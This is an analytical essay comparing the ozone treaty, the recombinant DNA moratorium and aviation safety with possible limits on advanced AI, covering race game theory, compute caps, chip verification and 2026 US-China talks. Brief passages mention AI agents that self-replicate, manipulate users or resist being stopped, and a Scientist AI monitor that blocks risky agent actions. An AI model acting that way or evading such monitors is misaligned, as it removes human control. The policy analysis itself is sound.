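The DC-10 shows how much the industry has relied on deaths to force action. The near miss in 1972 led to voluntary bulletins. After the 1974 crash killed 346 people, a binding order based on those same bulletins followed within three days, although the technical information had hardly changed.

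If a hazard's first serious accident could be unrecoverable, as some people fear of advanced AI, people would have to respond to a near miss as firmly as aviation responds to a crash. Aviation has sometimes done this. The clearest examples are the repairs that followed some of the thousands of alerts NASA has sent out. But most of these repairs were cheap, such as correcting a chart or repainting a sign. When a near miss called for redesigning an aircraft, grounding a fleet or closing a route, the people in charge tended to wait.

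## What three chosen successes can and cannot show

The ozone treaty, the biologists' moratorium and the safety of airliners have little in common. The table compares them on six conditions that people often credit for their success.

| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap substitute | For sprays, yes; for refrigerants, only once limits looked likely | None when the halt began | None for flying, though many repairs were cheap |
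| Few producers | Fewer than half a dozen major ones | No, but a small field with a few leaders | Few aircraft makers, many airlines |
| Scientists in the lead | They raised the alarm; officials negotiated the treaty | Yes | No; mainly investigators, regulators, pilots and airlines |
| Clear causal evidence | Clear about the cause, unclear about the amount of harm | No | Usually, after a crash |
| Harm visible before action | Not before the American spray ban; yes before the treaty, though scientists still disputed the cause | No | Usually |
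| A way to check compliance | National reports on production and trade, and measurements of the air | Almost none during the halt | Certification and flight data |

### Which conditions precaution can do without

Successes are the right cases for testing whether a condition is necessary for precaution, because a single success that lacked the condition shows that it isn't. None of the six conditions clearly passes this test. Biologists stopped their experiments even though there was no evidence of harm and nobody was inspecting their laboratories. Airlines became very safe even though flying had no substitute and scientists weren't in charge.

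But the main evidence against three of the conditions is the recombinant DNA moratorium, and there was hardly any hazard for it to reduce. Someone who does not count the moratorium as a success can still believe that precaution requires clear causal evidence, a way to check compliance and perhaps a small number of producers. Whether or not the moratorium counts, precaution does not require visible harm, since the United States banned most CFC sprays before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

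Aviation is also weaker evidence against the need for substitutes than it looks, because nobody gave up flying. The biologists gave up most of the experiments for only seven months. Of the three groups, only the users of CFCs gave up a valuable product for good, and they had a substitute. So all three cases fit the narrower claim that people permanently give up something they value only when they have a substitute.

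### Whether precaution changed the outcome

A precaution deserves credit only for the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the harm that would have happened, but scientists can simulate it in the case of ozone.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year without limits. It used a computer model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds all affect one another. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Severe polar losses occurred all year instead of only in spring. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern middle latitudes.

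In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Air there was rising faster, which cooled it until it allowed the same kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. People monitoring only the tropics would have had decades of reassuring measurements before the collapse.

The negotiators at Montreal had seen a forecast that similar growth would cause a loss of about 10% within 75 years. The later simulation projects a much larger loss, at least partly because the older models left out those surface reactions. If the simulation is roughly right, governments acted on a large underestimate of the danger.

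In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), Young, Harper and colleagues examined what the extra ultraviolet light would have done to plants. They simulated one world with the treaty, one with CFCs held at their 1960 level and one with CFCs growing by 3% a year. They assumed that plants would take up 3% less carbon for every 10% increase in plant-damaging ultraviolet light.

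In the simulated world where CFCs kept growing, plants and soils held 580 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century than in the world with the treaty. The extra carbon dioxide in the air caused about 0.85°C of warming, and the CFCs themselves caused another 1.7°C. The assumed effect on plants is uncertain, because researchers know little about how plants respond to such high doses of ultraviolet radiation. But when Young and colleagues reduced that effect to a tenth, the loss was still 325 billion tonnes.

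The larger problem is the assumption that CFC production would have kept growing by 3% a year whatever happened, making it 19 times as large after a century. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, pointed out that people in this simulated world never learn that CFCs harm ozone, even when the effects become clear in the 2040s. Young and colleagues accept that damage to crops would probably have led governments to act, and that their results for 2100 were unlikely even without the 1987 treaty.

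A fairer test would simulate a delayed treaty rather than no treaty. If production had grown 3% a year, governments that waited 15 years would have had to eliminate over 50% more of it, with 15 more years of emissions already in the air. The existing simulations are good evidence that CFCs could have done enormous damage, but much weaker evidence of how much this treaty prevented, since a later one might have prevented some of the same damage.

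To estimate what countries would have done without the treaty, Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, studied how CFC production varied with income in about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988. Production rose with income up to about $16,000 per person and then fell. From this pattern, they projected that world production would have tripled in fifty years. That is slower growth than the 3% a year in the simulations, which would have more than quadrupled production over the same period, but it is still far from a phase-out.

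Others have argued that the treaty changed little at first. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the differences in how far countries cut their emissions in the late 1980s. One would expect this if each country had acted in its own interest. Sunstein relied on this research to argue that many countries had reason to act alone.

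Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, re-examined Murdoch and Sandler's analysis and found that most of its emissions data were estimates, which overstated the cuts. The estimation method also seemed to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner used the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, the pattern did not hold. In their reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) argued that governments could respond only to the data available at the time, which were the data in the original study.

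This is a reasonable defence of a theory about what governments intended. But the treaty's effect depends on what countries emitted, and on that point Wagner's objection is hard to answer. The dispute covers only the early cuts, however. Even if countries would have made those cuts anyway, they might not have gone on to end production.

Nobody can make a similar estimate for the recombinant DNA moratorium. Biologists had no measured chance of an outbreak to put into a model, whereas atmospheric scientists could start from known chemistry. There was also almost no danger to avert. Katja Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests finding out how often harmless organisms escaped from laboratories after Asilomar, which would at least test the containment.

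The biologists' precautions may also have had a hidden drawback. David Baltimore told Grace that worry about weapons made with recombinant DNA had probably reduced concern about natural germs, which he considers more effective weapons.

In aviation there was plenty of harm to prevent, but jets, simulators, radar and reporting systems all spread over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. Countries set up reporting systems at different times, so researchers could check whether accidents fell faster in countries that had started one than in those that had not yet done so. Fatal crashes are probably too rare for this comparison to work well. Lesser incidents are more common, but a new reporting system also reveals more of them, so recorded incidents might rise even as flying became safer.

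### The problem with picking successes

In all three cases, people still got most of what they wanted. Families still had refrigerators, biologists went back to cloning genes and passengers kept flying. These cases can't show that precaution succeeds when it lets the activity continue, because all three are successes and failures may have the same feature.

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) describes scholars who studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil and noticed that all of them tightly controlled workers and unions. Many concluded that this control helped the countries grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. In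 a much larger sample that included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Geddes claims only that the fast-growing countries could not have established the theory, not that these results disprove it.

The DC-10 cargo door is another check on conclusions drawn from the three successes. The defect had a known cause, a single manufacturer and a repair that would have let airlines keep flying, yet the FAA issued no binding order until after the Paris crash. These conditions may make precaution more likely, but even together they do not guarantee it.

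Picking successes also makes it impossible to tell how often people heed warnings. Suppose there have been 200 serious warnings about technology. An optimist thinks that each had a one-in-two chance of leading to timely precaution, and a pessimist thinks the chance was one in twenty. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change our beliefs,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the optimist is right ÷ chance of the evidence if the pessimist is right)

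If somebody drew three warnings at random and people had heeded all three, that would be very strong evidence for the optimist. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 if the optimist is right and 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000 if the pessimist is right. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so even odds between the two would become 1,000 to 1 in the optimist's favour.

But writers chose ozone, recombinant DNA and aviation by looking for successes, not by drawing warnings at random. The optimist expects about 100 successes among the 200 warnings and the pessimist about 10, so a writer who wants three will almost certainly find them in either case. Finding three therefore leaves the odds between the two views even.

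Three successes would be stronger evidence for the optimist's view if serious warnings were rare. If there had been only 20 such warnings, the pessimist would expect one success and put the chance of at least three at about 8%. The optimist would be almost certain to see at least three, so that result would be about 13 times as likely on the optimist's view as on the pessimist's.

The 20-warning example is unrealistic because there have been many more warnings than that. PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, describes a European review of 88 cases that people had called false alarms. Only four clearly were, which is some reassurance for people who worry that precaution is usually wasted, though the other 84 were not necessarily all real dangers.

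Collections of failures have the same weakness. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* began in 2001 with 14 case studies, and in many of them people had ignored clear evidence of a hazard. Adding the three successes to those 14 would not produce a success rate, because the agency chose cases to learn from late action and the other writers chose cases that offered hope.

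### What the successes do show

Andersen, Rockström and colleagues call the treaty "proof that humans can organize to protect the global commons" in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*. They are right that this is possible, since one success is enough to show it.

Successes can also show how precaution works. DuPont stopped searching for substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and resumed when it returned, and the treaty's adjustments took effect sooner than amendments adopted at the same meetings. Each comparison is within a single case, so it is useful even though the case was chosen for its success. The comparisons don't show whether another industry or treaty would behave the same way.

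### Comparisons that would settle the disagreements

To learn how often and under what conditions people heed warnings, researchers would have to collect warnings without regard to how they turned out. They could take every warning of a certain kind published in a given decade, including false alarms, and find out what people did about each one.

NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alerts about aviation hazards, which are close to such a list. Researchers could take a random sample, check whether anybody fixed each problem, and record what the repair cost. That would test the suspicion that people in aviation fix cheap problems promptly and put off expensive ones. The evidence for this so far comes mostly from a few famous disasters.

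Settling whether science or politics decided the ozone case requires comparing cases in which the science was the same. In the 1970s, Americans and Europeans had the same theory and the same substitutes for aerosol sprays but acted differently. The difference must have come from something else, such as consumer pressure or the influence of manufacturers. One such comparison cannot separate the effects of those two, but several might.

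One way to test whether the small number of producers explains these successes is to look for hazards with equally few producers where action came late. Lead in petrol, which has its own chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume, is a good candidate. A few companies made the additive, and it stayed on sale for decades after doctors first warned about it in the 1920s.

The disagreement about substitutes is partly about timing. It would help to know how often industry found a substitute when governments threatened limits before one was on the market. If it usually did, governments can reasonably set limits first, as they did with refrigerants. If it usually failed, the CFC makers may have been lucky with their chemistry.

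Testing whether governments act on what their countries stand to gain or lose requires estimates that officials made before they decided, from countries that refused to act as well as those that agreed. For ozone, Sunstein has such estimates for the United States but not for Britain. Testing whether scientists would restrain themselves without the threat of a law requires comparing those who expected one if they did nothing with those who expected none. The biologists at Asilomar expected a law, so their case cannot show whether conscience would have been enough.

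## What restraint on advanced AI would cost, and whether anything can replace it

Users of CFCs could give up a valuable product because they had substitutes. Limits on the most capable AI systems would put far more money at risk, and it is unclear whether developers could sell a safer kind of AI instead.

### How much money is at stake

CFC sales were about $1 billion a year in the mid-1980s, or roughly $3 billion in today's money. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American investment in data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which is around 280 times as much. Comparing investment with sales exaggerates the gap, because many other businesses depended on CFCs. In the 1970s, DuPont's spokesman claimed about $8 billion a year for those businesses. That is about $50 billion in today's money, and the investment in data centres is still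 some 17 times as large.

The cost of restraint is growing. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects companies to invest $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, a larger share of the economy than Americans spent on canals, railroads or telecommunications. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Two of them cost more than the EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the entire United States, adjusted for inflation.

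The economy depends on this spending less than the totals suggest. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the United States without the boom, and found that data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because companies import most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6%, or about $200 billion a year. If the building stopped and the share gains vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession", but warns that the estimate comes from only one model. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based mostly on analysis done by June, found that those gains also appeared small and that most firms used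 AI lightly or not at all.

A halt would therefore sacrifice fairly little of what the economy produces today. The larger loss would be whatever more capable systems might produce later, which investors are paying for but nobody can measure. Developers have the same reason to exaggerate that loss as DuPont had in 1990, when it warned of severe disruption. Limits could also be much narrower than a halt to construction. If governments only stopped companies from training more capable models, people could keep using existing ones, and companies would still need data centres to run them.

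Even narrow limits would meet strong opposition. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet are together expected to invest over $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time exceed what their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on banks, private credit funds and other outside investors, who would share the losses if demand for AI fell short. These five companies have other things to sell, as DuPont did, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. Under a strict limit, their position would be closer to that of the fossil fuel companies, which Jehn contrasts with the makers of CFCs.

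### Whether a safer kind of AI could compete

Refrigerator makers did not need the chlorine in CFCs, but with AI, the dangerous abilities may be the ones customers pay for. Grey and Segerie note that a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself, and that one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. Many customers want an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts on its own. A good agent keeps working towards its goal despite obstacles, which would also make an agent with the wrong goal hard to stop.

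But much of AI's value may not require autonomy. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, pursues no goals in the world, yet it earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Developers can also weaken a particular dangerous ability and still sell the model. The Chinese company Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

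Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, proposed a more general replacement with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI, and its purpose is to explain the world without acting in it. It would have two parts:

- A world model would generate theories that could explain the data. It would keep several theories in play and give each a probability, so that the system did not become overconfident in one of them.
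- An inference machine would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities.

A medical researcher could ask how likely a molecule is to shrink a tumour and which experiment would best test it. People would then decide whether to run the experiment. Today's developers train models to imitate people and then to please them. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid both kinds of training, which they think can lead to deception and unintended goals.

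Scientist AI could also guard against other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and block it if the chance exceeded a limit people had chosen. The protection would depend on that limit and on the accuracy of the estimates. If the limit were a one in 100,000 chance of disaster, a million actions just below it would still cause about ten disasters on average.

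The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test a finished system against commercial agents, so it gives little evidence that Scientist AI could compete with them. It might not, because a customer who wants a program written gets more from a system that writes and tests it than from one that gives advice. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will be better even at answering questions, because they can choose what to look up or calculate. Anyone could also turn a question-answering system into a crude agent with a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Using Scientist AI to guard commercial agents avoids competing with them, but it makes them safer without replacing them.

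Limits on AI might improve the prospects of safer designs, as limits on CFCs did for their substitutes. Without limits, AI developers have little reason to invest in a design that does less than their current products. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue safer designs, much as Greenpeace pursued hydrocarbon refrigerators.

An important weakness of the comparison is that DuPont already had candidate chemicals, while AI researchers do not yet know whether a system can be extremely capable and reliably free of goals. Limits would give companies a reason to find out, but the answer might be no. Companies in a hurry might also settle for an ordinary agent with a few restrictions added, much as CFC makers settled for HCFCs, which were too close to the chemicals they replaced.

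### When a country would gain by holding back alone

If AI has no good substitute, a country that restrains it will give up a lot and will want to know what it gets in return. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. Whether a country's leaders would expect to gain from restraining AI alone depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

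Many people assume that countries would lose by holding back alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies races for greater capability as a prisoner's dilemma. In one scenario, a defence minister would most like to speed up work on autonomous weapons while a rival keeps to a limit. This preference is plausible, but it is an assumption of the test, not a finding about governments.

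Katzke and Futerman (2025) disagree in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that states have reason to race only if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that the risks of war and of losing control are also highest in that situation. They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but does better by racing if the other races.

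A small example shows how both views can be right. Two equally advanced states each choose to race or pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests valuing keeping the present balance of power at 1, winning the race at 2 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0.5, and that each state that races has a chance *p* of losing control of its AI and causing a catastrophe for both.

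A state that races alone has an expected value of 2 × (1 − *p*). If both race, they avoid catastrophe with probability (1 − *p*)². If they do avoid it, each has an even chance of winning, so the outcome is worth 1.25 to each on average. The table shows the expected value for one state.

| *p* | Both pause | It races, the other pauses | It pauses, the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
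| 5% | 1 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 1.13 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 55% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

At 5%, both states would rather race than agree to pause. At 30%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, but if both race they get 0.61 instead of the 1 they would get if both paused. At 55%, they are in a trust dilemma, where each wants to do whatever the other does. At 70%, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

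These thresholds are high because a value of 0 treats a catastrophe as only modestly worse than losing the race. Leaders who feared human extinction would count it as far worse. If they valued it at −10, a 10% risk would make racing alone worth 0.8, less than the 1 they would get from a joint pause. Katzke and Futerman use the same 10% risk in their example. But if winning were worth 4 and catastrophe 0, a state would gain by racing alone until the risk reached 75%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, depending partly on the size of the winner's advantage and the gap in capability between the two states.

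The example also assumes that a state reduces the danger by pausing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that it does not, because the rival will go ahead anyway. A state whose rival is racing then faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it races or pauses. In the example, it would expect 1.25 × (1 − *p*) from racing and 0.5 × (1 − *p*) from pausing, so racing is better at any risk below 100%. A worse catastrophe would lower both figures equally, so racing would still be better. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a more destructive war gives a country more reason not to attack, because attacking invites retaliation.

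The assumption is reasonable for two rivals at about the same level. It is much less convincing for a country with a long lead, because its rival could not build the dangerous system soon and a pause would give everyone more time. It also matters less if the rival would agree to pause too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to remove the temptation to cheat, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. In a trust dilemma, each side mainly needs good evidence that the other is holding back.

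How quickly a state could detect cheating matters in both. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 1 to a state, and that breaking it starts a race with a 30% overall chance of catastrophe. If the other side notices at once and each side is equally likely to win, cheating is worth about 0.88. If the cheating state can build a secret lead and win nine times out of ten, cheating is worth about 1.3.

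The EPA could use atmospheric chemistry and medical data to estimate the benefits of acting on ozone depletion. Nobody has comparable data on the chance of losing control of an advanced AI system, so two governments could study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about their own interests.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington on 23–25 September 2026. The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that they had not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety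 channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He then told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke reports that China's official account had a single line on the AI talks, about coordinating, preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

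The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as described by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He added that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

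None of these agreements requires either country to slow its development of AI. American policy is consistent with a belief that the risk is low, or that a pause would only let China catch up. The chip restrictions slow China without limiting American developers.

Xi's position is harder to interpret. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would give China less to lose from a joint limit. Chinese officials also publicly dismiss talk of existential threats as American fearmongering. But Thorbecke argues that the government has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that might threaten Communist Party rule. A Chinese policy framework published in September added loss of control to its list of AI risks.

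The incident channel could be useful if the two countries are in a trust dilemma, because neither would have to give up any capability and each could get some evidence of what the other is doing. But they would have to tell each other about serious failures in their own companies' systems, and a government that sees itself in a race has good reason to hide those failures.

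## How few companies build advanced AI, and whether a limit could be checked

A government that expects its rival to hide failures will want to check for itself. Checking was fairly easy with CFCs, because a handful of companies made most of them and anyone with the right instruments could measure them in the air. Advanced AI also comes from a handful of companies, but outsiders can see very little of what those companies are training.

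### How concentrated the industry is

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models available in late 2026. Their main Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. There are about as many of these companies as there were major CFC producers, but they are in only two countries, so an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every frontier developer.

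Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia designs the largest share of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips go into data centres that are hard to hide. A one-gigawatt campus uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

This is why most people who draft AI treaties want to limit computing power, or compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these drafts and quotes an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Governments can find chips, withhold them and count them. Carlsmith noted that algorithmic progress is much harder to monitor.

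The United States and its allies already withhold chips from China, with mixed results. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. But the newsletter cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At about $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough to train several large models at once.

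The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) goes further and says that technology controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. Many of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes that the controls hurt, so they have a reason to call the controls ineffective. But they are probably right that China would accept a system under the United Nations more easily than one that depends on American export rules.

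### How more developers could catch up

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. The best of them are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. A developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so it cannot cut off further supply as a CFC maker could by ending sales.

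The gap between the best open-weight models and the best models overall may not be closing. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the best open-weight models gain about 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Epoch estimates 16.6 points a year for the best models overall. If both trends continued, the gap would widen by about three points a year, although the estimates may cover different periods.

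Open-weight models would not become safe if they fell further behind the leading developers' models, because a model that can help somebody make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading developers' models are getting cheaper as well as better. That is a good argument about who will win customers, but it does not show that open-weight models are safe.

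Companies can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability, and its developer doesn't have to repeat all the work that produced the stronger model. This is a problem for a limit on compute, because the new model's training may stay under the limit even though its abilities came from a model that exceeded it.

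The cost of using AI is also falling. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, this is six times as fast as the price of computing has fallen, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the drop.

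### What falling costs do to a fixed limit

A treaty that limits compute would cap the number of operations anyone may use to train a model without permission. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations, and better methods divide the number needed for a given ability by *r* every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take 10²⁶/*r*³ in three years.

At Epoch's rate of 13, *r*³ is 2,197. But that rate is for running models, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. A limit would apply to training, and training costs can change at a different rate. For example, a developer can spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. Epoch AI finds that better software lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute, but the training rate may not be 13, so the table includes slower ones.

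The last column shows how many Nvidia H100 chips it would take to finish the training in 100 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table assumes that developers get 40% of that in practice.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after three years | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
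| Thirteenfold | 4.6 × 10²² | 13 |

If the number of chips needed fell sixfold each year, a project that needs a huge data centre today would need about $4 million of chips in three years, which a university could afford. If it fell thirteenfold each year, the chips would fit in a couple of servers. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor far more people. CFC regulators did not face this problem, because nobody found a way to make CFCs with a two-hundredth of the equipment.

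The table may be too pessimistic, because these rates come from years when companies spent enormous sums looking for better methods. A treaty that slowed the leading developers would probably slow those discoveries too, particularly if companies stopped publishing them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable yet. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that many took far fewer. President Biden's order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have covered most of Anthropic's models that year.

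On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on counting compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods because governments would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If smaller clusters can also use them, secret projects become easier and a pause cannot last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest. He guesses that the first version of Fable, Anthropic's top model, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer with methods three times as efficient would still need 10²⁶ to match it. This is plausible, but the same disclosure had just led Nesov to halve his estimate of the chips used for another series of Claude models. Kaplan also says compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Finding a way to train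 a model with less compute takes many experiments, so a limit on how many chips a developer owns might last longer than a limit on a single training run.

### What inspectors could look for

CFC-11 drifted to scientists' instruments, but a newly trained model gives off no comparable signal. Satellites can show a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the last was much more capable than any model it sold. The public learned how they compared because Anthropic chose to publish the figures.

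Negotiators have faced similar problems with weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared five international security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Four of them show how much the powers of inspectors vary:

| Agreement | How parties check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites and reports to the UN Security Council | Iran built a secret programme, exposed in 2002 |
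| START treaties between the United States and Russia | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspections, some at short notice | Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine inspections, and further ones after an accusation | Syria used chemical weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme |

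Inspections help, but inspectors were not the first to discover either secret programme. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's, and defectors revealed the Soviet one. Similarly, foam makers in China helped investigators trace the new CFC-11. An AI treaty might therefore depend as much on protecting employees who report violations as on monitoring data centres.

START I offers the closest model for checking chips. It let inspectors stay at some missile factories around the clock and examine every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make advanced chips in the same way, record where each chip goes and later check that it is still there. Governments would then know how much computing power each country has, but not how it is used. To check that too, researchers working on hardware-enabled guarantees want to build a tamper-resistant device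 into each chip. The device could confirm how someone had used the chip without revealing their code, but chips already in use don't have one.

Treaty proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals set several limits. Under one such proposal, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

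Under most proposals, the limit would be revised over time. One would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a limit may need revising every couple of months. The first adjustments to the Montreal Protocol took more than eight months just to come into force. An AI treaty would need a much faster procedure, perhaps one in which the limit falls automatically each year unless the parties vote to stop it.

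Scholefield and colleagues use compute only to decide which models need scrutiny. A network of government AI safety institutes would audit models above the limit, along with the developer's security and management, and could halt the work. An outdated limit would do less harm because auditors would judge the model itself, but the tests they would rely on are still unreliable. A small change in a question's wording can alter the result, and Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

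### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers could then agree on common limits, as OpenAI's leaders want.

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

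perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4, so it did as well as it would have by choosing at random among four tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. In practice, developers use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

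Perplexity falls when developers find better methods as well as when they use more chips. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would therefore not become outdated in the way the table shows, at least for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. An employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

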